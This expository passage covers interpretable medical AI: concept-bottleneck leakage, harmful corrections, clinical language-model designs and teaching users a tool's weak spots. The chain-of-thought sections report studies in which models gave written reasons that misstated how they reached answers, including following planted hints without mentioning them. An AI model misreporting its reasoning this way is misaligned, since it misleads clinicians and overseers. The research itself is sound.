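I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where Ĉᵢ is the value a user can change and the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts. What the tumour's grade contributes to the answer must sit in the entry for grade, without a second copy elsewhere. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after the software has replaced every concept with its true value.

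The test used the bird photographs and 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled extra values and the new penalty identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage. Its concept predictions were almost as accurate as the leak-free model's, and it identified more birds as the software corrected those predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the leak-free model shared. Without the penalty, the average was 2.0.

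This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts much as a clean one does. The doctor still doesn't get a full explanation of the answer, because she cannot tell what the 500 other values stand for. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a clean model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain the right answer either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. If the predictor is a weighted sum, a designer can at least show the extra values' total contribution on a separate line, so that the doctor can be more cautious when that contribution decides the answer.

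### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the two conditions are not enough to make corrections work, because the result also depends on the predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept to its true value can increase the average error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

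Their proof constructs an example, which is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose that a severity score gives 1 point for a veil and 10 points for a hidden factor that is not on the list. The model's extra value does not record the hidden factor directly. It records only whether the veil entry and the hidden factor differ. As long as the predictor has the original veil entry, it can work out the hidden factor from the two. For a patient who has both, the true score is 11, but the encoder misses the veil:

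| | Veil entry | Extra value | Hidden factor, as the predictor infers it | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | Absent | They differ | Present | 10 |
| After the correction | Present | They differ | Absent | 1 |

The doctor's correction is accurate, but it increases the error from 1 point to 10. The extra value was computed from the original entry and stays the same after the correction, so the predictor now infers the hidden factor incorrectly. In general, if the hidden factor is worth b points and the encoder is wrong with probability p, correcting every mistake raises the average squared error from p to b²p. A smaller p brings the model closer to sufficiency, but b can still be arbitrarily large.

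This contrived example shows that the conditions offer no guarantee, not that real tools usually behave this way. Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty would also expose the problem here, because correcting the only concept is the same as correcting all of them. With more concepts, the penalty covers only the case where every concept has its true value, but a busy doctor will check two or three.

Correcting only some entries can do harm even without leakage. The lesion tool's weighted sum started at −2, added 2 for a veil and 1.5 for irregular streaks, and subtracted 1 for a regular network. Suppose a melanoma has a veil and neither of the other findings, but the encoder reports only irregular streaks. The estimated risk is 38%. If the dermatologist removes the streaks, the estimate drops to 12%, because the false streaks had partly made up for the missing veil. If she also adds the veil,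 it rises to 50%.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. During training, the software corrects a random set of concepts, S, then corrects one more, i, and compares the error in the answer, ℓ, before and after:

penalty = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S)).

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or changes nothing. The software may reduce the penalty by adjusting the predictor and the extra values, but not the concept estimates. Otherwise, the model could make corrections look harmless by distorting the concepts.

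They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With only the penalty for the fully corrected state, a full set of corrections reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one point where the model did worse than with no corrections. Adding the new penalty cut this to 51.4% and reduced the average size of the worst setback by 93%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004 in units of the training loss. About 78% of the species predictions were correct with either method. Corrections did harm more often when the list of concepts left more of the task unexplained.

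About half of the orders still included a harmful point, but the remaining harm was very small on average. Averages can hide individual patients for whom a correction makes a large difference, as in the melanoma example. Verghese and colleagues point out that they corrected concepts in random order, while real users follow some policy. The software also always supplied the true value, whereas doctors will sometimes supply a wrong one.

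### A checklist for the development team

The order matters, because a fault in an early step can make the later tests meaningless.

1. Write a definition for each concept and have at least two experts label the same few hundred cases separately, with "cannot tell" as an option. If they often disagree about a concept, rewrite its definition or drop it.
2. Compare any labels from older records or general-purpose models with the experts' labels, one concept at a time. Replace those that do poorly, and never copy a finding to every patient with the same diagnosis.
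3. Train a simple and a flexible predictor on the experts' labels alone. If neither is accurate enough for the clinic, look for missing concepts before building an encoder.
4. Train the encoder, then test it on cases where the finding and the diagnosis come apart, such as harmless lesions with a veil and melanomas without one. An encoder that recognises the diagnosis and fills in the findings will fail here.
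5. Blur or cover the area that shows each finding, and compare the effect with that of covering an area of the same size elsewhere. If the value hardly moves, the encoder is using something else.
6. Measure leakage against a model with rounded concepts, and try to predict the answer from the displayed values alone. If the model keeps extra information on purpose, show its contribution on the screen.
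7. Simulate corrections with the experts' labels, starting with one entry, then two or three in the order the screen suggests, and finally all of them. Count the cases that cross the referral threshold in the wrong direction. If there are too many, retrain with both penalties and test again.
8. Let clinicians who did not build the tool look for faults planted in it, such as a mislabelled example or a detector that responds to ink. If they miss them, the display needs work even when every other test has passed.
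9. Repeat steps 4 to 7 after each retraining and before using the tool with a new camera or at a new hospital.

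## Building tools on language models whose reasoning can be checked

Doctors record much of what they know about a patient as free text, which a language model can use directly but a scoring system or an additive model cannot. A language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A doctor can ask it for a diagnosis and the reasons for that diagnosis. The reasons look like the medical justifications that Swartout wanted from XPLAIN. However, XPLAIN's reasons came from the record of how the program was built, and nothing in a language model's design ensures that the reasons it writes are the ones behind its answer.

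### Why written reasons are not enough

Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model produces its text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it. The steps can therefore influence the answer, and they often improve it. But the doctor's question also comes before the answer, so the model can compute the answer from the question without relying on the steps. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by computing its answer from the concepts alone.

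*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating a model's written steps as a faithful explanation of its answer. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps and not on an unstated cause, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The steps don't have to describe every internal calculation, as long as they give a correct simplified account of what produced the answer.

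Models often break these conditions. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. Researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it relied partly on a memorised approximation. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

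Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the written steps matching the model's actual computation.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reviewers can use a checklist to verify what a text states, but not why the model produced it. To test why, researchers have to change the input and run the model again, because reading the steps more carefully does not answer that question.

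*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

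The other 90% of the reasons may still have been true. A doctor with several findings that point to pneumonia would also keep her diagnosis if one were removed, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses such combinations. They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they are comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. The models got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so the first share covers far fewer answers. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the removals.

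Their test with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question naming one option as correct. When the line named a wrong option, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases but still chose the wrong option 80% of the time. A doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could have the same effect.

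Barez and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that hint tests can overstate the problem. A subtler cue also had little effect on the models. When option B was the correct answer to every example question, they were almost no more likely to choose B on the next question.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar removal test of six models on 150 exam questions. In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect, but its answer changed only when the heart defect was removed. Across all the models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts.

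There are simpler explanations for that difference. Easy questions may contain more evidence than a model needs, so the model can still be right when some is removed. Models are also less consistent when they are unsure. When the researchers asked each question ten times without changing it, the average consistency of the answers ranged from 73% to 96% across models. Some answers would therefore probably have changed even if nothing had been removed.

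### Three designs

Doctors can't run these tests for every patient. Designers can instead use one of three methods to limit how much of the answer a doctor has to take on trust.

| Design | What it guarantees | What remains opaque | What the expert must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model extracts findings, and a small visible model computes the answer | Only the displayed findings affect the answer | How the language model interpreted the text | Each finding against the text, and whether any are missing |
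| The language model contains a layer of named concepts | The concepts' contributions add up to the score, if nothing bypasses the layer | How the text becomes concept values | Whether each concept means what its label says |
| The tool links each claim to a source passage | The passage exists and the expert can read it | Why the model made the claim | Whether the passage supports the claim and applies to this patient, and what the tool left out |

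### Extracting findings from a clinical note

Suppose that a language model fills in the scoring system for complications described earlier, using this note:

> 82-year-old woman, cough and fever for three days. Very confused after hip operation last year. Today alert, knows the date and where she is. Breathing rate 32, blood pressure 84/50.

The tool displays each finding next to the words it came from:

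| Finding | Entry | Quotation from the note | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Present | "Very confused after hip operation last year" | 2 |
| Fast breathing | Present | "Breathing rate 32" | 1 |
| Low blood pressure | Present | "blood pressure 84/50" | 1 |

The total is 4, which corresponds to a risk of 73%. The doctor reads the first quotation and sees that the confusion occurred last year. She changes the entry to "absent", which lowers the score to 2 and the risk to 27%. If the hospital considers intensive care for patients above 50%, this correction changes the decision. She doesn't need to know why the language model made the mistake to correct it.

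Software can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the note. Findings that the model misses are harder to catch. If the note recorded that the patient had "not been making sense since this morning" and the model marked confusion as absent, there would be no quotation to alert the doctor. The designer can reduce the chance of such errors by requiring a quotation for absent findings too, such as "alert, knows the date and where she is". If the model can't supply one, the tool can mark the finding as "not mentioned", show the risk both without confusion (27%) and with it (73%), and prompt the doctor to decide.

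Leakage is possible here too. The language model might be more likely to mark a doubtful case of confusion as present when the rest of the note describes a very sick patient. Asking about each finding separately, without telling the model what the score predicts, should reduce this risk.

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on 4,293 reports from three hospitals, although a language model also made the final diagnosis. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got every diagnosis right for 72.0% of patients when it worked from the radiologists' free text, and for 87.1% when it received structured findings and clinical information about the patient. The clinical information may account for part of the gain, but the result suggests that a structured list can preserve the information needed for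 a diagnosis.

Replacing the final language model with a scoring system could still reduce accuracy, so a team should measure the loss on its own records. It can compare three versions: the language model answering directly, the scoring system using findings that doctors entered, and the scoring system using extracted findings. Suppose these are right in 85%, 82% and 76% of cases, respectively. Three of the nine points lost come from the scoring system and six from extraction, so the team should work on extraction first.

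### Putting concepts inside the language model

An ordinary language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers and uses that list to score every possible next word. A model with a concept layer first computes values for named concepts, and each word's score is a weighted sum of those values. If "infection" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for the word "antibiotics", it adds 1.8 to that word's score. A user who sets "infection" to zero can see the score fall by exactly 1.8.

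Long answers are difficult to explain because each word has its own set of contributions. If each word of a 200-word answer used 500 concepts, about as many as mattered in the language model that Barbiero and colleagues examined, a full explanation would have 100,000 contributions. Corrections are also more complicated than in an image model. If the model has already written "antibiotics", that word still influences the rest of the text after the user removes the concept "infection", so the software has to apply the correction from the start and rewrite the answer. The design is easier to use when the model only chooses between a few answers, such as "admit" and "discharge", because the user then has one set of contributions to read.

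Barbiero and colleagues' concept-based language models matched an opaque one, but they were small, and size matters a great deal in medicine. In Wang and colleagues' test, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) were right for only about 30% of patients, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, was right for 87.1%. A hospital therefore needs to compare a concept-based model with the best model it could otherwise use, not only with one of the same size. To add a concept layer, it also needs access to the model's internal workings, which suppliers of closed models don't provide.

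### Linking claims to sources

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026) explains that a language model's parameters don't link back to the texts it learned from. An answer based only on the model's training therefore comes with no source that a doctor can check. To provide one, the tool first searches a collection such as clinical guidelines or the patient's record. It gives the most relevant passages to the model, which cites a passage for each claim. The tool should display the passage directly from the collection so that the model cannot alter it.

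Suppose the tool advises stopping a drug when a measure of kidney function falls below 45. The doctor opens the linked guideline and reads that she should review the dose below 45 and stop the drug below 30. She can correct the error without knowing what caused it.

Source links don't show why the model made a claim, because it might have made the same claim without the passage. This matters less than it does for a written chain of thought. If the passage supports the claim, the doctor can rely on the claim whether or not the model used the passage. Similarly, a radiologist can check a spot on an X-ray even if the heat map that led her there doesn't reflect the model's computation.

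However, an answer can be misleading even if every claim in it is true. A tool might support a diagnosis with five accurate quotations and omit the test result that rules it out. A doctor who checked all five quotations would not discover the omission. One precaution is to run a separate search for evidence against the diagnosis and display the results alongside the evidence for it.

Ko (2026) recommends traceable sources, human verification and control over which model version is in use for generative tools in healthcare. Evidence that such measures prevent harm is still limited. In *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) reviewed research up to the end of 2025 and found only partial, retrospective evidence that searching for sources and similar safeguards protect patients from invented advice about insulin doses.

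### When the most accurate tool is opaque

All three designs restrict what a language model can do or add work for the doctor, which may be hard to justify if an unrestricted system is much more accurate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October alongside a paper in *Science*, announced results of this kind for the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that another opaque model, from OpenAI, was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency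 cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

MAI-DxO does produce something a doctor can read. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked through a case by asking questions, ordering tests and then committing to a diagnosis. A single language model played a panel of five doctors. One listed the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, one chose tests, one looked for contrary evidence, one objected to wasteful spending and one checked the panel's work.

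The questions, tests and results form an exact record that a doctor can check. The panel's debate has the same weakness as any chain of thought, and the language model writes the panel's probabilities as text without showing a calculation. If the panel raises the probability of a disease from 30% to 60% after a blood test, the increase is justified only if the result is 3.5 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. A doctor can judge whether that ratio is plausible, but she can't assume that the model compared the two likelihoods.

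Most of the accuracy also seems to come from the underlying model. In Nori and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 79.9% with it. In that comparison, the panel mainly helped by cutting the estimated cost of each case from $7,850 to $2,397. A more expensive version of the panel scored 85.5%.

The October results show that MAI-DxO outperforms general physicians working alone on simulated cases, but not how well a physician would do with its help. MAI-DxO was wrong in about 52 of the 304 complex cases, and nobody knows how many of those errors a physician would have noticed.

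A doctor could make the system's results worse. Suppose she rejects one in five of its correct diagnoses and replaces half of its wrong ones with the right answer. Together they would be right in about 75% of cases, which is much better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone. Because the system is right about five times as often as it is wrong, she has to correct its errors at nearly five times the rate at which she rejects its correct answers to match its accuracy. A transparent display would have to help her distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones very reliably.

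That calculation assumes the system would be as accurate in a hospital as in the simulation. In Nori and colleagues' simulation, another language model answered the system's questions using the complete case file, including the final diagnosis. If the system ordered a test that was not in the file, this second model invented a result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and found that none revealed the diagnosis. But real patients forget which drugs they take, and real notes contain old or mistaken information. An expert who can see what information a tool has used may catch such errors, a benefit the simulation did not measure.

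Wang and colleagues had six radiologists diagnose patients from 500 brain-scan reports, with and without diagnoses and written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an opaque language model. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and their average time per report fell from 61 to 53 seconds. The diagnosis changed in 128 cases, and 24 of those changes were wrong. No group saw the diagnoses without the reasoning, so the study can't show whether the reasoning contributed to the improvement or to the errors.

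Microsoft's next study will not answer the question either, because it will not test MAI-DxO as an aid to physicians. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently, according to EconoTimes. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the study will focus on deciding which patients in emergency waiting rooms need care most urgently.

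For open-ended diagnosis, a team may have no readable model to choose, because no scoring system covers hundreds of rare diseases. An opaque system is still useful if it suggests possibilities that a doctor can confirm with a biopsy or blood test, but the doctor should not treat its suggestions as a complete list. *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that language models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the conditions a doctor should consider.

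The choice is different for a recurring decision based on the same few findings, such as whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. The team can build a scoring system that uses extracted findings and test it against an unrestricted language model on the same patients. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians on rare and complex cases does not predict which of the two would perform better.

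## Teaching users where the tool fails

A doctor can follow every step of a scoring card and still not know how often it is right. The card for predicting complications gives a patient with 4 points a risk of 73%, but someone has to measure outcomes to find out whether 73% of such patients have a complication. If the developers' records contained few transplant patients, the card could be badly wrong for those patients without looking any different.

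Users can't learn where a tool fails from a single accuracy figure. Suppose a tool is right in 855 of 900 routine cases (95%) and 45 of 100 rare ones (45%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, but the rare cases account for 55 of its 100 errors. A doctor who relies on the overall figure will trust the tool just as much in a rare case, where it is wrong more often than right.

Suppose also that the doctor alone would be right in 90% of the routine cases and 70% of the rare ones.

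| Who decides | Routine cases right | Rare cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| The doctor | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| The tool on routine cases, the doctor on rare ones | 855 | 70 | 925 |

The doctor does best by following the tool on routine cases and deciding the rare ones herself. To do that, she has to recognise a rare case and know that the tool is weak on such cases.

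### What to tell users before their first case

*Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019), a study of onboarding, or training before first use, reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the tool's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

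A tool reproduces the grading habits of the pathologists who labelled its training data. If they tended to grade borderline cancers severely, the tool will too. A tool designed to miss as few cancers as possible will raise more false alarms. A user who knows that this was the design objective can give more weight to a negative result than to a positive one.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google tried to give this information to 20 pathologists who were about to grade prostate biopsies with and without an AI assistant. The team prepared slides and sent a short reminder in each of the study's eight weeks. The slides covered the training data, the qualifications of the people who labelled it, what information the assistant did and did not have, and where it performed well or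 poorly.

Standard accuracy measures were of little use to the pathologists, who did not know how their own accuracy compared on the same kinds of case. The team therefore compared the model with unassisted general pathologists and found it notably better at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. The slides advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it indicated group 1, because they might be about to grade too high. In a survey afterwards, pathologists named this as the most useful part of the training.

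The pathologists also asked how the model performed on difficult material, such as crushed tissue. At first nobody could tell them, because the labels recorded only the grade of cancer. The team later labeled difficult material too, mainly to improve the model after its progress had slowed. A team that labels such material from the start can both train the model on it and warn users about it.

The model made some errors that no person would make. For example, it could mark half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. A pathologist who sees this without warning might stop trusting the assistant even where it is reliable. Individual engineers knew of different quirks, so someone had to collect them.

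With the assistant, the pathologists agreed more often with specialists and worked faster. But they all received the training, so the study can't show how much the training contributed. Three years later, *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) still described a lack of understanding of how to introduce these tools to people without technical backgrounds.

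### Describing weak spots in words

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about how a tool performs on a particular kind of case, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They recommend that these statements be simple, help users decide what to do, and cover only common or serious errors, because people start to ignore constant warnings. Developers can't always fix the weakness instead, since new training data may be expensive and correcting one fault can introduce others.

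The experiment recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants identified fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, or species of birds. Each judged 30 items alone, with an AI's answers, or with those answers and descriptions of the AI's weak spots. The researchers set the AI's answers themselves, making them right for 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another.

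On the review and bird tasks, people with the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. They did not do significantly better on satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better on any of the three tasks than that of people who saw only the AI's answers.

The descriptions worked as intended for one group of birds. The AI often confused two species of woodpecker that people could tell apart unaided. Seeing its answers made people worse at telling them apart, and adding the description removed this harm. With hotel reviews, participants who saw the description learned that the AI was right only 20% of the time when a review had more than three exclamation marks. They could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time, but they did no better on these reviews than the other groups. They did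 do better on the ordinary reviews, apparently because they followed the AI more once they knew where most of its errors were.

A warning about where a tool fails is most useful when the user has another way to reach the answer. A dermatologist who learns that a tool is unreliable on the soles of the feet can examine a mole there herself or order a biopsy. A non-specialist with the same warning may need to refer the patient.

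### Learning the weak spots from examples

Users could also work out the weak spots themselves from cases the tool got right and wrong, but many draw the wrong lesson. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked people to describe the patterns they saw in such examples, and only half did so accurately. Those who did made significantly better decisions.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. The software needs records of how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. A language model then drafts a description of each group from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside.

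The software tests the draft by finding the case outside the group that fits the description best and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and prompts for a new draft. For instance, one group contained pictures of empty highways at night, but the first draft didn't mention the lack of cars. The search found a picture that fit the draft but showed a night-time street full of cars, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

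Each lesson starts with a case. The user gives an answer, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and then sees the description of the group, both accuracy rates and more examples. She repeats any lesson she got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with lay people who looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. About 50 people in each condition judged 20 photographs each.

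| Who judged the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI's answers | 77.2% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% |
| The same, after lessons and with advice on each photograph about whether to use the AI | 79.9% |
| The same, with the advice but no lessons | 81.4% |

Only the lessons without the extra advice produced a statistically significant improvement over just seeing the AI's answers. People who had taken them also needed about two seconds less per photograph. A version of the lessons with examples and feedback but no descriptions raised accuracy to 80.4%, which was not a significant gain. That version also used a different method to find the groups, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

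Everyone in the experiment, including people who took no lessons, first read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph. It was 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% for those with none. A user can't apply this, because she is trying to work out whether there is a traffic light. A warning such as "Less reliable in photographs of busy streets at night" would be more useful, if it were true, because she can see that the street is busy and dark before she decides. The advice about grade groups 1 and 2 avoids this problem by starting from the pathologist's first impression.

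A second test, on exam questions, found no benefit from the lessons. People scored 52.8% alone, 75.0% with answers from GPT-3.5, and 74.4% with both the answers and the lessons. GPT-3.5, an older language model, scored 72.9% by itself. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to overrule a model that was so much better than they were, and that its written explanations sometimes already indicated uncertainty.

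### Checking a description

A description of a weak spot can be wrong. Software may group cases badly, a language model may describe a group loosely, and a developer may generalise from a few memorable errors. To check the description, the team first turns it into a rule for selecting cases. For "the tool is unreliable on thick skin", the rule could be to select cases where the record gives the site as a palm or sole. If the rule needs judgement, as "blurred photograph" does, two people should apply it separately without seeing the tool's answers.

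The team then applies the rule to cases that nobody used to train the tool or write the description. Suppose 40 lesions fit the rule and the tool is right on 22 of them, or 55%. With so few cases, the tool's true accuracy on such lesions could plausibly be from 40% to 70%. Even 70% is far below the 95% it achieves on routine cases, so the warning is justified, but the team should give users the range or the count instead of a precise 55%.

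Apparent weak spots need to be confirmed on new cases because a search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. If a tool is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and a developer divides 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20, there is an 89% chance that the tool's accuracy will be 75% or less in at least one group. On new cases of that kind, its accuracy would still be about 90%.

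The team should also test the cases just outside the rule. If the tool does equally badly on the tops of the feet, the description is too narrow. If all 18 errors are on soles, the description is too broad and will lead doctors to ignore good advice about palms.

The check has to be repeated whenever the model changes. An update might correct the errors on soles and create new ones on scalps, and experienced users would still be watching for the old ones. Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis and giving users new descriptions with the new model.

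Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If the tool with 90% accuracy moves to a specialist hospital where 30% of cases are rare, its overall accuracy drops to 80%, even though it is still right in 95% of routine cases and 45% of rare ones. Separate figures for each kind of case are therefore more likely than a single average to remain true in a new hospital. They can still change, so the team has to measure them again at each new hospital.

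### Reliability on similar cases

A tool can show how well it did on earlier cases like the current one, so that users don't have to remember its weak spots. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) recommends this for physicians, citing an experiment with 272 people. It reports that telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them the AI's record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

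For the experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, including Wang, recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for research participants. Participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because it required no expertise.

The AI was a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. To define similar cases, the researchers trained one more tree to predict where the forest would be wrong. Each leaf of that tree holds a group of people, and some participants saw how often the forest had been right about that group, for instance 82.5% of the time. Other participants saw a confidence score instead, which reflected how strongly the forest's trees favoured the answer.

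| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Wang reports the results for overall accuracy correctly. But people who saw an ordinary confidence score did as well as those who saw the record on similar cases, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the record. Both groups did significantly better than people without AI, but the researchers recruited that group separately rather than by random assignment. A comparison with people who saw only the prediction matters more to a designer, and the paper includes no significance test of overall accuracy for that comparison.

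The original data also contradict the claim about confident errors, because showing the record on similar cases made participants more likely to accept them. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the figure shown with the prediction was suitably low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the record on similar cases cut the odds that participants followed a wrong prediction by about 45% when the figure was low, but nearly doubled them when it was high. Misleadingly high confidence scores raised the odds even more, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

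A reliability figure on the screen can therefore cause over-reliance if it is wrong, so it needs the same checks as a written description. The forest was right about 90% of the people in its training data and 80% of new people, so a record based on training cases would overstate its accuracy. The tree that defined the groups was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the forest would be right. A medical tool should also show how it defines "similar" and how many cases the figure is based on. Without the number of cases, a doctor could take "right in 75%" as much stronger evidence than "right in 6 of 8 similar cases" provides.

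Participants with the extra figures used the AI differently but did not report understanding it any better. They found out after every decision whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn the outcome, so she has fewer chances to discover that a figure is misleading.

### Flagging or declining a case

A tool can also mark an answer as doubtful or give none. If the tool with 90% accuracy declined all 100 rare cases and the doctor decided those herself, together they would be right 925 times in 1,000. Real tools identify doubtful cases less accurately. Suppose this one declines 60 of the rare cases and, by mistake, 100 of the routine ones. If the doctor follows every answer it does give, they are right 910 times. That is only 10 more than if she had always followed the tool, and she has to decide 160 cases alone.

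The doctor sees the other 40 rare cases without a warning. The tool is still right in only 45% of them, but she has more reason to believe its answers if she has learned that it declines hard cases. The screen should also show when the tool has declined, because a blank space could look like a normal result.

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann et al., 2026) presents FlowXAI, a tool that grades each of its own diagnoses. It classifies cancers of a type of white blood cell using flow cytometry, which measures proteins on thousands of individual cells. Several modules apply threshold rules for these proteins to a blood sample, and a decision tree combines their results. The software expresses their agreement as a score between 0 and 1. A diagnosis is "confident" if the score is exactly 0 or 1, "probable" if it is within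 0.2 of either end, and "challenging" otherwise.

The same parts that produce the diagnosis also produce the grade. Modules trained on the same samples can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Thrun and colleagues measured how often each grade was right on 19,493 samples from a laboratory in Munich. They trained on 80% of the samples and tested on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits.

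| Grade | Usual share of samples | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 52% to 73% | 94.3% |
| Probable | 20% to 35% | 86.9% |
| Challenging | 7% to 12% | 79.5% |

The grades are informative, but a haematologist could not safely skip the confident cases. In 1,000 samples with 620 confident, 280 probable and 100 challenging diagnoses, these rates would produce about 93 errors. About 35 would be among the confident diagnoses and only about 21 among the challenging ones, because confident diagnoses are so much more common.

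When the researchers cut the training set from 15,594 samples to 512, the share of diagnoses graded confident fell to 49% and the share graded challenging rose to 21%. A useful grade should change in this way, because there is more reason to doubt a tool trained on fewer patients.

Thrun and colleagues also report that FlowXAI's confident diagnoses were more accurate than those of an earlier neural network. This comparison favours FlowXAI because it includes only FlowXAI's easier cases but all of the network's. A fairer test would also exclude the network's least certain cases. When FlowXAI's confident and probable diagnoses were combined, covering 89% of samples, it was only slightly more accurate than the network.

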